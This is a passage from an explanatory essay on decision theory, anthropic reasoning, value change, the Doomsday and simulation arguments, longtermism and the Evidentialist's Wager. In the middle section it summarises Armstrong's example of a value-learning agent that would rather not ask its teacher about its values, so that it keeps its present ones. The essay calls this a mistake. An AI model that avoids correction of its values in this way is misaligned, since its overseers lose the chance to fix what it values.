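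According to one reply, it is always sensible to commit oneself to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to. On this view, the disagreement between copies is like the one between an impatient person's earlier and later selves, and a rational agent should settle both by negotiating with itself. But A has read her label and B has nothing to offer her, so the negotiation would have to happen before the copying. If B could also give up 1 so that A gained 3, even selfish copies would want a binding agreement, because each would gain 2 overall if both did this.

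Another item on Dai's list suggests that reflection needn't lead a causal decision theorist towards updateless choice. Suppose nine-tenths of a population are updateless agents and the rest are causal decision theorists. They pair up at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without knowing which kind of agent they face. With the payoffs used earlier for twins, the updateless agents do best as a group by cooperating, which earns them 1.8 each on average. The causal decision theorists defect and average 2.8, so they have no reason to change. One reader thought this was no more serious than the familiar fact that it pays to be able to cheat when everyone thinks you can't. That explains why the causal decision theorists do better, but it doesn't give them a reason to become updateless.

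### Following a plan one never made

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny discusses why someone who isn't already updateless might act as if she were, starting from an agent without indexical values.

She might simply commit herself. She can't foresee every problem, so she resolves to act in each one as she would now want to commit herself to act if she knew about it. The post calls her new decision theory "Son of X", where X is the theory she held when she made the resolution. If Omega had already made its prediction by then, whether she pays can still depend on X. As with a late agreement to pay, she can pay if X is EDT, but not if it is CDT. Whatever X is, the resolution gives her no reason to pay if she was "born into" the problem, already facing it before she could commit herself.

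She might also care about what happens in histories other than the one she observes, perhaps because she thinks they exist too. This could lead her to pay Omega even if she was born into the problem. But Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about a history in which a digit of π is different.

Third, she may suspect that she is in Omega's simulation. As in Newcomb's problem, this suspicion changes a causal decision theorist's choice only if the simulated agent cares about the real one's goals. But Omega doesn't have to simulate an agent that does. To predict an agent that wants paperclips, it could simulate one that reasons in the same way but wants staplers.

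Finally, she might adopt UDT because she has rejected every alternative. Stastny thinks the strongest argument of this kind is that the alternatives rely on dubious reasoning about one's own location.

Little of this helps with a selfish A who has read her label. She knows she is A, and B is part of the actual history, so caring about B would be ordinary altruism. UDT can't advise her until she has decided what replaces "me" in her values. A commitment could bind her, but only if Ann made it before being copied. If someone copied Ann in her sleep without warning, A has no such reason to pay.

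A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a simpler rule for an AI: do what its creator would want. Ann is A's creator in a sense, so under this rule A would pay. Another reader called it "pass the buck" decision theory. The rule doesn't always lead to cooperation, because two programmers who would defect against each other will also want their programs to defect. It is also unclear why an agent should accept its creator's authority. Natural selection produced us, but few of us think this obliges us to have as many children as possible.

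### When the later self has other values

Values can change without any copying. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks.

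The nobleman needs these precautions because he expects to resist his own plan. An updateless agent in his place would give the land away himself at fifty, because he would still evaluate his whole plan with the utility function he had at twenty. He would treat his new love of property as just another observation. This is consistent, but it means that the values that guide his choices never changed.

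The designers of an AI may want it to keep its values. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, or "tile". Earlier research on tiling considered agents that act only on what they can prove. To trust a successor that uses the same proof system, such an agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents this. Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, including several versions of UDT. Such results can help show that an agent will keep its values, but they don't show whether it ought to.

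People often expect their values to change and don't regard this as a malfunction. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) asks which utility function you should use when you know that your preferences will reverse in two hours. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes facing a slower version of this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as a single person.

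A collective can decide by taking a weighted average of its members' values. Suppose that giving away the land is worth 10 to the nobleman at twenty and nothing to him at fifty, while keeping it is worth nothing to him at twenty and 6 at fifty. The collective gives the land away if the younger self's weight is more than 0.375. But neither self's values determine that weight, and it is hard to say what makes the 10 and the 6 comparable. Pettigrew's own example adds another difficulty, because the self who values being a parent may exist only if he adopts, in which case his choice also determines which selves belong to the collective.

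An earlier self can also plan to leave some decisions to a later one, but under updateless choice it will do so only if this is good by the earlier self's standards. This might be the case if the two selves depend on each other. The young nobleman may be willing to save for his old age only if he expects the old man to honour some of his wishes. The old man is then like Parfit's hitchhiker, who got her lift because she was going to pay for it.

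Some changes of value look more like discoveries. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, discusses agents that learn what to value much as they learn facts. Following present values can conflict with learning new ones. Suppose an agent gives gardens and libraries equal weight because it thinks each is equally likely to be what it should value. It can build one garden or three libraries, and it expects its teacher to say "gardens" if asked. Asking would lead it to build the garden, worth 0.5 by its present values, instead of the three libraries, worth 1.5 in total, so it would rather not ask.

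This agent is making a mistake. If it trusts its teacher and expects the answer to be "gardens", it should already be confident that gardens are what matter, so it loses nothing by asking. But this solution works only if there is a right answer to learn. It isn't clear that the nobleman has learned anything by fifty, and he and his younger self would probably disagree about whether he had.

### The point of view of the universe

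Moral philosophers debated the outside view long before decision theorists did. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that, from "the point of view of the Universe", one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He thought an egoist who says her happiness is good from that point of view has to admit that other people's happiness is good too. But he had no argument against an egoist who says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness. He concluded that egoism and impartial benevolence both seem rational, and he could find no proof that they always require the same acts.

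Sidgwick thought that if it makes sense for an egoist to ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, it also makes sense to ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Parfit developed this into an objection to egoism. Egoists hold that a person's reasons depend on whose happiness is at stake but not on when it comes, and Parfit thought this combination was hard to defend.

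Evaluating complete histories doesn't require accepting Sidgwick's impartiality. A utility function over histories can count only Ann's welfare, even if that looks arbitrary to someone who isn't Ann.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to turn this apparent arbitrariness into an argument. He claimed that someone who acknowledges only reasons that refer to herself fails to see herself as one person among others who are equally real, just as someone who sees no reason to prepare for tomorrow's needs fails to see the present as one time among others. He took a more moderate position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he held that a person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, but that a strong desire to climb Kilimanjaro gives a reason only to the person who has it.

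On this later view, an outsider can still understand reasons of the second kind. She can know every value of V(h, i), and so know that A has a reason to refuse and B has a reason to wish A would pay. But this knowledge doesn't give her a single utility for each history, which the policy formula requires.

Bernard Williams thought that people should not deliberate from the outside standpoint. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job researching it. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians would probably tell him to accept. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, because it requires him to treat the convictions on which he has built his life as just one set of preferences among everyone's.

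Williams took the argument further in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). When I ask what I should believe about a coin, I can instead ask what is true of the coin, and that question doesn't mention me. I can't remove myself from the question of what I should do, because the answer has to be something that I do, based on desires that I have. I can stand back from my desires and examine them, but this doesn't give me everyone else's. If Williams is right, a selfish A isn't making a mistake when she refuses to pay. Ann's plan expressed what Ann cared about that evening, and A needs a reason of her own to follow it.

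The usual reply is that one can judge a way of life from outside without deliberating from there. Sidgwick thought that people may promote general happiness best by often acting from other motives. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes a man who cares for his wife out of love, but who would try to live differently if he thought his life could not be justified from a more general point of view. Judging a life this way resembles choosing a policy, since the best policy from outside may have people look after their own families without calculating.

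Williams doubted that anyone could keep these two ways of thinking apart. Someone who values loyalty only because it is useful will be tempted to calculate whether to stay loyal when doing so means giving something up. This is a real danger, but people do seem able to keep the two partly separate. For example, a judge can love her son and still agree that judges shouldn't try their own children.

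Another reply is that George can include his convictions in his utility function, because a complete history includes what George does. He could then refuse the job and still maximise expected utility. However, if weapons work by George makes a history worse, he should take a weapons job this year whenever that would stop him from taking two later. Many people with George's convictions would refuse this year's job regardless, so their values still seem to refer to "now".

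The essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* raises the possibility that the outside standpoint has its own, very strange values. It imagines people who understand everything and find that reality is "really into helium", although they don't care about helium themselves. One reader replied that something must then have gone wrong with their motivation. But it is hard to see what could persuade them of this if nothing they care about favours helium. Ann is in a better position when she looks at tomorrow from outside, at least if she already cares about both of the people who will wake up.

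## Decisions about extinction and the long-run future

Ann knew exactly who would wake up in her history, but when we think about human extinction, we don't know how many people our history contains, and most of them may not be born yet. Some philosophers and physicists think we can estimate the number from our own place in the order of births. Others think what we should do today depends on how many people elsewhere are making the same choice.

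### The Doomsday argument

About 50 billion people were born before anyone alive today, according to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), although the figure depends on which of our ancestors count as human. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 100 billion or 10 trillion, and that everything we know about wars, diseases and asteroids makes the two equally likely.

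Under SSA, each of us should reason as if drawn at random from everyone who ever lives. The chance of being the 50-billionth person is then 1 in 100 billion in the short history and 1 in 10 trillion in the long one. Our birth rank is 100 times more likely in the short history, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the short history rises from 50% to 100/101, or about 99%. This is the *Doomsday argument*, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed.

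Under SIA, the long history starts with 100 times as much weight because it contains 100 times as many people. Learning one's birth rank then cancels this factor of 100.

| Probability of the short history | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering one's birth rank | 50% | 1% |
| After considering it | 99% | 50% |

Beauty's credence in heads rose in the same way, under either assumption, when she learned that it was Monday.

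The argument doesn't need two precise hypotheses. If our rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, there is a 95% chance that we aren't among the first 5% of people, in which case fewer than 1 trillion people will ever live. But the limit depends on which sequence we use. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* points out that the same person can run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo*. The two limits don't contradict each other, because *Homo sapiens* could end by evolving into something else while the genus continues.

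An example by the physicist Sean Carroll raises another difficulty. In one theory, 10 trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti, and in a rival theory, nobody lives there. If we are random observers, the fact that we aren't lizards seems to count heavily against the first theory, even though nobody has looked. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* answers that "Tau Ceti" refers to a star by its relation to us. The first theory therefore places the lizards somewhere other than where we are, so if it is true, we shouldn't expect to be lizards.

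A similar answer weakens the Doomsday argument. We usually estimate the risk of extinction from the present onwards. The hypothesis that trillions of people will be born *after us* already places us near the beginning, so our low birth rank is no evidence against it. The Doomsday argument works only if the 50% applies to a description of history that doesn't specify our place in it, and it is hard to see what evidence anyone has for such a figure. A defender could reply that one should still have some prior from before one knew the date.

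### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA avoids the Doomsday argument by favouring histories with many observers, and Nick Bostrom devised an example to show how strongly it favours them. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two universes, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to find out which is real when a philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, the larger universe is already a trillion trillion times more likely.

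Armstrong points out that this requires the larger universe to contain more observers in the philosopher's position. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would give the two universes equal weight. Armstrong therefore supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion.

Suppose the philosopher can take a bet that wins £1 if the universe is the larger one and loses £L if it is the smaller one. If he is a total utilitarian, he values a policy of accepting at

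1/2 × 10²⁴ − 1/2 × L,

so he accepts if L is anything below 10²⁴. Now suppose the physicists run their experiment, which gives the wrong answer once in a billion times, and it indicates the smaller universe. He will still risk about £10¹⁵ to win £1. But he no longer claims to know better than the experiment. He agrees that the universe is almost certainly the smaller one, and he bets on the larger one because so many philosophers would win if it were real.

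Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, since he doesn't care what the others win, and that the example seems paradoxical because we imagine him as selfish. But by Armstrong's analysis of Beauty and Snow White, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher, who ignores universes that don't contain him, has only one chance in 10²⁴ of being the one who exists in the smaller universe. He hardly ever loses there, so he accepts the same extreme bets as the total utilitarian, and the paradox remains for this kind of egoist.

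According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), SIA suggests that we live in a universe crowded with civilisations, yet astronomers haven't detected any. The paper concludes that supporters of SIA need something that limits the number of observers, and treats this as tacit support for its own model of destructive "infections". This seems too quick, because SIA gives extra weight only to observers who could be us, none of whom have detected other civilisations. A universe full of easily detected civilisations would contain few such observers, so SIA wouldn't favour it.

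### A coupon on survival

Armstrong also turns the Doomsday argument into a choice. Suppose an event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, Ω people will live in total, and if it doesn't, only ω will. Another event Y also has probability p but is unrelated to survival. An agent chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

An average utilitarian divides the £1 by the number of people in the history where she gets it. The two coupons are therefore worth

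X coupon: p/Ω

Y coupon: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω].

Suppose p is 1/2 and Ω is 100 times ω. In units of 1/ω, the X coupon is worth 0.005 and the Y coupon is worth 0.5 × (0.005 + 0.5) = 0.2525, which is 50.5 times as much. A total utilitarian doesn't divide by anything, so each coupon is worth 50p to her and she is indifferent between them.

Someone who believed the Doomsday argument and cared only about her own money would make the same choices as the average utilitarian. After considering her birth rank, she would give X a probability of 1/101 and Y a probability of 1/2, which is 50.5 times as high. But the average utilitarian thinks X and Y are equally likely, and prefers the Y coupon because £1 raises the average more when the history contains fewer people.

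Her preference also depends on who gets the money. If everyone who ever lives receives £1 when the chosen event happens, the average utilitarian is now indifferent, while the total utilitarian values the X coupon nearly twice as much as the Y coupon (50 against 25.25, in units of ω). This does not mean that she is unusually confident of humanity's survival.

Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. The coupons support only the narrower conclusion that someone can bet as if doom were near without believing it. They don't establish the value of p or refute a person who accepts SSA.

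The coupons don't measure how bad extinction would be, either. If every life contains the same amount of welfare, survival adds 99ω lives' worth of welfare for the total utilitarian and nothing for the average utilitarian. So the average utilitarian may have less reason to prevent extinction, even though her choice of coupon makes her look more afraid of it.

### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

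A simple model suggests that the higher risk of extinction implied by the Doomsday argument is no reason to work harder to prevent extinction. Suppose the risk is the same in every century and we value each century that humanity survives equally. We can expect 99 more centuries if the risk is 1%, and four if it is 20%. Removing the risk for this century alone adds one expected century in both cases, raising the totals to 100 and five.

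An *existential risk* is one that threatens humanity's survival or development. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that, across a range of models, pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that people often overestimate the value of reducing such risks because they ignore the background risk that would remain.

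The result is different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. We can then expect about 800 centuries of survival, and removing this century's risk raises the figure to 1,000, a gain of 200. A high estimate of the present risk therefore supports prevention if we also expect the risk in later centuries to be low.

People who take a high risk of extinction seriously may also discount the future more and have less incentive to protect it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis, compares the risk that one person dies with the risk that everyone does. Both risks make people impatient, because it is better to consume early if they might not be alive later. Having children can partly offset this effect for individual mortality, but not for extinction.

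### Living at an important time

Arguments for acting now often assume that the present is uniquely dangerous or decisive. Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill distinguishes this claim from *strong longtermism*, the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he was struck by how often people hold both views. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew would put the probability of living at the most influential time ever above 30%.

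MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that ours is probably not the most influential time in history. Few times can be, so we need very strong evidence to think that ours is. If history contains a million centuries and we treat ours as a random one, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. He also argues that people have become better informed and more capable over time, so later generations will probably be better placed than we are to do good.

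He asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century. Spending it now is better only if each dollar does at least 131 times as much good today as it would in a century, setting aside the risk that someone will steal or misuse the fund. Money invested to prevent extinction is useless if extinction happens before it is spent.

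This exception suggests a reply to the argument from random centuries. A civilisation can destroy itself only once, and the first centuries in which it has the means to do so are natural candidates for the most influential. These centuries come early, so a prior that treats every century alike may be wrong. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and says that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways. For instance, events in a century might determine how the rest of history goes, even though an extra dollar spent in that century would achieve very little.

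### A second Doomsday argument

Evidence that we are among the most important people who will ever live may be bad news if our being among them is otherwise unlikely. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) examines an argument of this kind. Suppose that each history in the earlier example contains 10 billion people whose choices matter most. They are 10% of everyone in the short history but 0.1% of everyone in the long one. If we are sure that we are among them, SSA again makes the short history 99% likely.

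Mogensen argues that this version doesn't share the crucial flaw in the original. But we can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. Suppose the long history also contains 990 billion people who seem to be among the most important but aren't. Then 10% of people seem important in either history, so seeming important is no longer evidence of doom. But then someone who seems important in the long history has only a 1% chance of being important.

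Both conclusions are discouraging for a person who asks what her own act will achieve. In the original example, she has about a 1% chance of being able to shape a long future. In the example with 990 billion mistaken people, the chance is 0.5%.

The calculation is different for someone who chooses a policy for everyone in her position. Let c be what each person loses by trying to shape the long-run future, and let B be the benefit each time an important person in the long history tries. If nobody is mistaken about being important, 10 billion people lose c in either history, and in the long one each of them also produces B. The policy is worth following if B is more than 2c, whereas a causal decision theorist who uses SSA would require more than 101c.

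If 990 billion people wrongly think they are important, they bear c too, and the policy is worth following only if B is more than 101c. These mistakes therefore cause a real loss, whereas the original calculation with SSA discouraged people only because it gave the long history too little weight.

### If most of one's copies are simulations

One way to seem important without being so is to live in a simulation of an important time. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is probably true:

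1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors.
2. Almost none of those that could run such simulations do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two are false, simulated people with experiences like ours will greatly outnumber the originals. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%. Riley Harris, in a summary of Teruji Thomas's *Simulation Expectation*, notes that the argument can be no stronger than our belief that there are many more simulated people.

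Most simulations of the present would probably end before they reached the distant future, because simulating a large civilisation would take enormous computing power. Suppose each original agent has 999 simulated copies, and the original and every copy can either try to improve the long-run future or help people nearby. Trying to improve the long-run future does an amount of good G if the original does it and none if a copy does. Helping people nearby does a small amount of good g in every case.

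As policies, trying to improve the long-run future is worth G and helping nearby is worth 1,000g. A causal decision theorist who is equally likely to be any of the thousand values these options at G/1,000 and g. Both values are a thousand times smaller, so she ranks the options the same way and prefers trying to improve the long-run future if G is more than 1,000g.

Halfers and thirders agree in this case because the agent knows how many copies there are. They can disagree if she doesn't, for example if there is a 50% chance of 999 simulations and a 50% chance of none.

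| How the agent reasons | She tries to improve the long-run future only if G is more than |
|---|---|
| Best policy, by the outside probabilities | 500.5g |
| CDT with generalised thirding | 500.5g |
| EDT with generalised double halving | 500.5g |
| CDT with SSA | 2g |
| EDT with generalised thirding | 999g |

A causal halfer is just over 50% confident that she is the original, so if G is 100g she works on the long-run future, although the policy of helping nearby is worth five times as much. An evidential thirder helps nearby if G is 600g, although the policy of working on the long-run future is then worth more. Causal thirders and evidential halfers choose the better policy in both cases, as they did in the absent-minded driver problem.

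### How much the far future still counts

Brian Tomasik used this reasoning in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) to question whether the far future matters astronomically more than the present. His estimate of how much more good we do by targeting the far future is

T × D ÷ (E/N + F).

T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, perhaps because future experiences are more intense. D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future reliably. E/N is the amount of near-term experience on Earth divided by the amount in the future of an average civilisation about to colonise space. F is the fraction of future computation used for detailed simulations of planets at our stage.

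Tomasik suggests 10⁴ for T, 10⁻³ for D and 10⁻⁶ for F, and thinks E/N may be less than 10⁻³⁰. If there were no simulations, targeting the far future would do at least 10³¹ times as much good. With his value for F, it does about 10⁷ times as much. A larger future doesn't raise the second figure much, because it also contains more simulations of people like us.

Tomasik therefore concludes that the far future probably still matters more, but by much less than some people think. F can't be greater than 1, so if his figures for T and D are right, the far future is still favoured by about ten to one even when almost all computation goes into simulating planets like ours. Short-term help can matter more only if T × D is less than 1, and his figures for both are guesses.

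A defender of the far future might say that even a small chance of being the original is enough reason to focus on the far future, because only the original's act could have astronomical effects. Tomasik replies that this treats the agent as just one of her copies. If all the copies choose alike, their combined help to those nearby may have astronomical effects too. The table shows the same difference between the causal halfer's choice and the best policy.

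He obtains the same formula from SSA with CDT and from counting the effects of all one's copies. The table shows that this match depends on treating the proportion of simulations as known. He also assumes that most simulations are short. Long ones are possible, but the civilisation running them has limited computing power, and he expects the futures inside them to be smaller in total than the real one.

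The simulation argument is also relevant to extinction risk. Preston Greene argues that anyone deciding whether to build detailed simulations should consider that our own world might be a simulation, and that building more might cause someone to switch ours off. If civilisations at our stage generally decide not to build any for this reason, there will be few simulated people, and we probably aren't among them. Greene raises the same worry about physics experiments that test whether the world is simulated.

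### The Evidentialist's Wager

Even without simulations, a large universe or a long future may contain many people who reason much as we do. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that this gives an altruist a reason to follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is probably correct.

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. The transparent box holds one dose, the opaque box holds ten or none, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one extra life. Under EDT, taking one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8.

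Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and weights the gain under each theory by her confidence in that theory. Taking both boxes then has a weighted gain of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and taking one box has a weighted gain of 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088. She would change her choice only if the stakes under EDT were more than 11.25 times as large.

Other people facing similar choices can provide those stakes. Her choice is evidence about theirs, so she should count the lives they save if EDT is correct, but not if CDT is correct, because she has no effect on what they do. If her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does the same by just one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think this number is modest, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

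The wager requires the agent to hedge between decision theories instead of following the one she thinks most likely. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the opaque box may hold a million doses and the transparent one holds a stick of gum. Even a committed two-boxer might feel that she should leave the gum. If the transparent box instead holds a million doses, and the opaque one may hold a million doses plus some gum, taking both seems better. EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, so our intuitions seem to follow the theory under which more is at stake.

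They admit that hedging leads to a regress. An agent who is uncertain which decision theory is right needs a further theory to tell her how to handle that uncertainty, and she may be uncertain about that one too. She might also give some credence to the view that she should just follow her favourite theory. They assume this problem has a solution.

### Good twins and evil twins

Someone who reasons as the agent does may not share her goals. In another of their cases, the agent can give $10,000 to a good charity for certain and may be able to give $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, but he gives to a harmful organisation, and each dollar he gives cancels a dollar of hers. According to EDT, one-boxing is better by $9,600 if she ignores the twin and by $4,800 if she takes him into account. According to CDT, two-boxing is still better by $10,000.

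MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a remarkable coincidence if good and evil twins cancelled out across a whole universe. Critics answer that an agent can act only on the balance she expects, not the actual one. If she has no idea which kind of twin is more common, they argue, her choice isn't evidence that things will go well or badly overall.

The critics are right about this, but only a small expected imbalance is needed. With a million people correlated at the same level, the agent in the medical example has to expect only about 1,025 more good twins than evil ones. She has weak evidence that good twins are more common, both because she herself combines her values with her way of reasoning and because people who reason alike may tend to have similar values. If she came to expect more evil twins, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, because the evil twins would then probably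 do less harm. So the wager can favour EDT while leaving it very unclear what EDT recommends.

Another objection is that an agent should give EDT no credence, because it implies that she should pay the honest researcher who writes about the scandal. But one implausible implication rarely justifies certainty that a theory is false, and CDT has implausible implications too. The wager also works for functional decision theory, which implies that she shouldn't pay.

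A more serious worry is that the wager requires so little credence in EDT. If 10¹⁶ people with the agent's values faced the same choice, EDT would determine what she should do even if her credence in it were about 10⁻¹⁵. The wager then relies on a tiny probability of an enormous value, much as the total utilitarian philosopher's bet did. *Fanaticism* is the view that such a probability can justify significant sacrifices, however small it is. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds two recent arguments for this view instructive but unpersuasive. An agent who rejects fanaticism can still accept the wager at a credence of 1%, but she needs some principle for deciding which credences are too low.

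*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) develops a related idea, in which distant agents with different values compromise by each giving some weight to what the others want. The model uses EDT and assumes a finite number of agents, although the paper acknowledges that a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation is most likely infinite.

### Infinite populations

SIA can fail even if every possible history is finite. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and creates 2ⁿ people if this takes n tosses. The history with n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ, so SIA gives it a weight of 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1. Infinitely many histories get this same weight, so the weights can't be scaled to give probabilities that add up to one.

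The policy formula doesn't need these weights, but a total utilitarian who uses it has the same problem. If each person can give herself a benefit of 1, the expected total is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on without end. The expected total is also infinite if the benefit is 2, so the formula no longer shows that the larger benefit is better.

Bounded utilities solve the problem in this case. Suppose a total benefit of x has a utility of x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. A policy of taking the benefit of 1 then has an expected utility of about 0.76, and a policy of taking the benefit of 2 about 0.86. But a bound affects how much extinction matters. On this scale, a history with 10¹⁶ good lives is better than one with 10¹⁰ by only about one part in ten billion. A utility that approaches its bound more slowly would make the difference larger, but the agent then has to choose the scale, which determines how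 much she cares about a long future.

Bounding utility is also not enough if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many good lives. The total value is then infinite whatever the agent does, so a utility that depends only on that total is the same for every policy. The agent needs another way to compare histories.

MacAskill and colleagues use a rule called *Expected Catching Up*. We compare the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions around the agent. One act is better if it has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. In the medical example, one-boxing eventually has the higher expected value if good twins outnumber evil ones in every large enough region. This holds however little credence the agent gives to EDT, as long as it isn't zero.

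Drawing the regions around the agent reintroduces an indexical value, because the assessment of an act can then depend on her location. Imagine people standing at every whole number on an endless line. An act would make everyone to the right of zero better off by 1 and everyone to the left worse off by 1. Every large region centered on an agent at 3 shows a net gain of 6, while every large region centered on an agent at −3 shows a net loss of 6. Two agents who know the whole history and care equally about everyone can therefore disagree about a policy.

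Ranking histories instead by their pattern of welfare alone, regardless of who or where people are, conflicts with the *Pareto* principle, on which a history is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose there is one person for each integer. In one history, only the people numbered 1 and above are happy. In another, person 0 is happy too. The second is better by Pareto, but it has the same pattern as the first, shifted by one place.

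*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) accepts that infinite rearrangements can change the value of a history. It adds up value over an expanding region and represents the running totals as an infinite number, which can reflect both finite and infinite changes. A person in an infinite universe could then count saving one life as an improvement.

Expected Catching Up also conflicts with Pareto, because moving the same people to different places can change how it ranks histories. MacAskill and colleagues report Amanda Askell's result that anyone who accepts Pareto and some other plausible assumptions must conclude that many pairs of infinite histories are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. They therefore claim only that someone who wants to avoid this conclusion will probably hold a view that supports their wager. An agent who accepts it may find that no policy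 for the long-run future is best.
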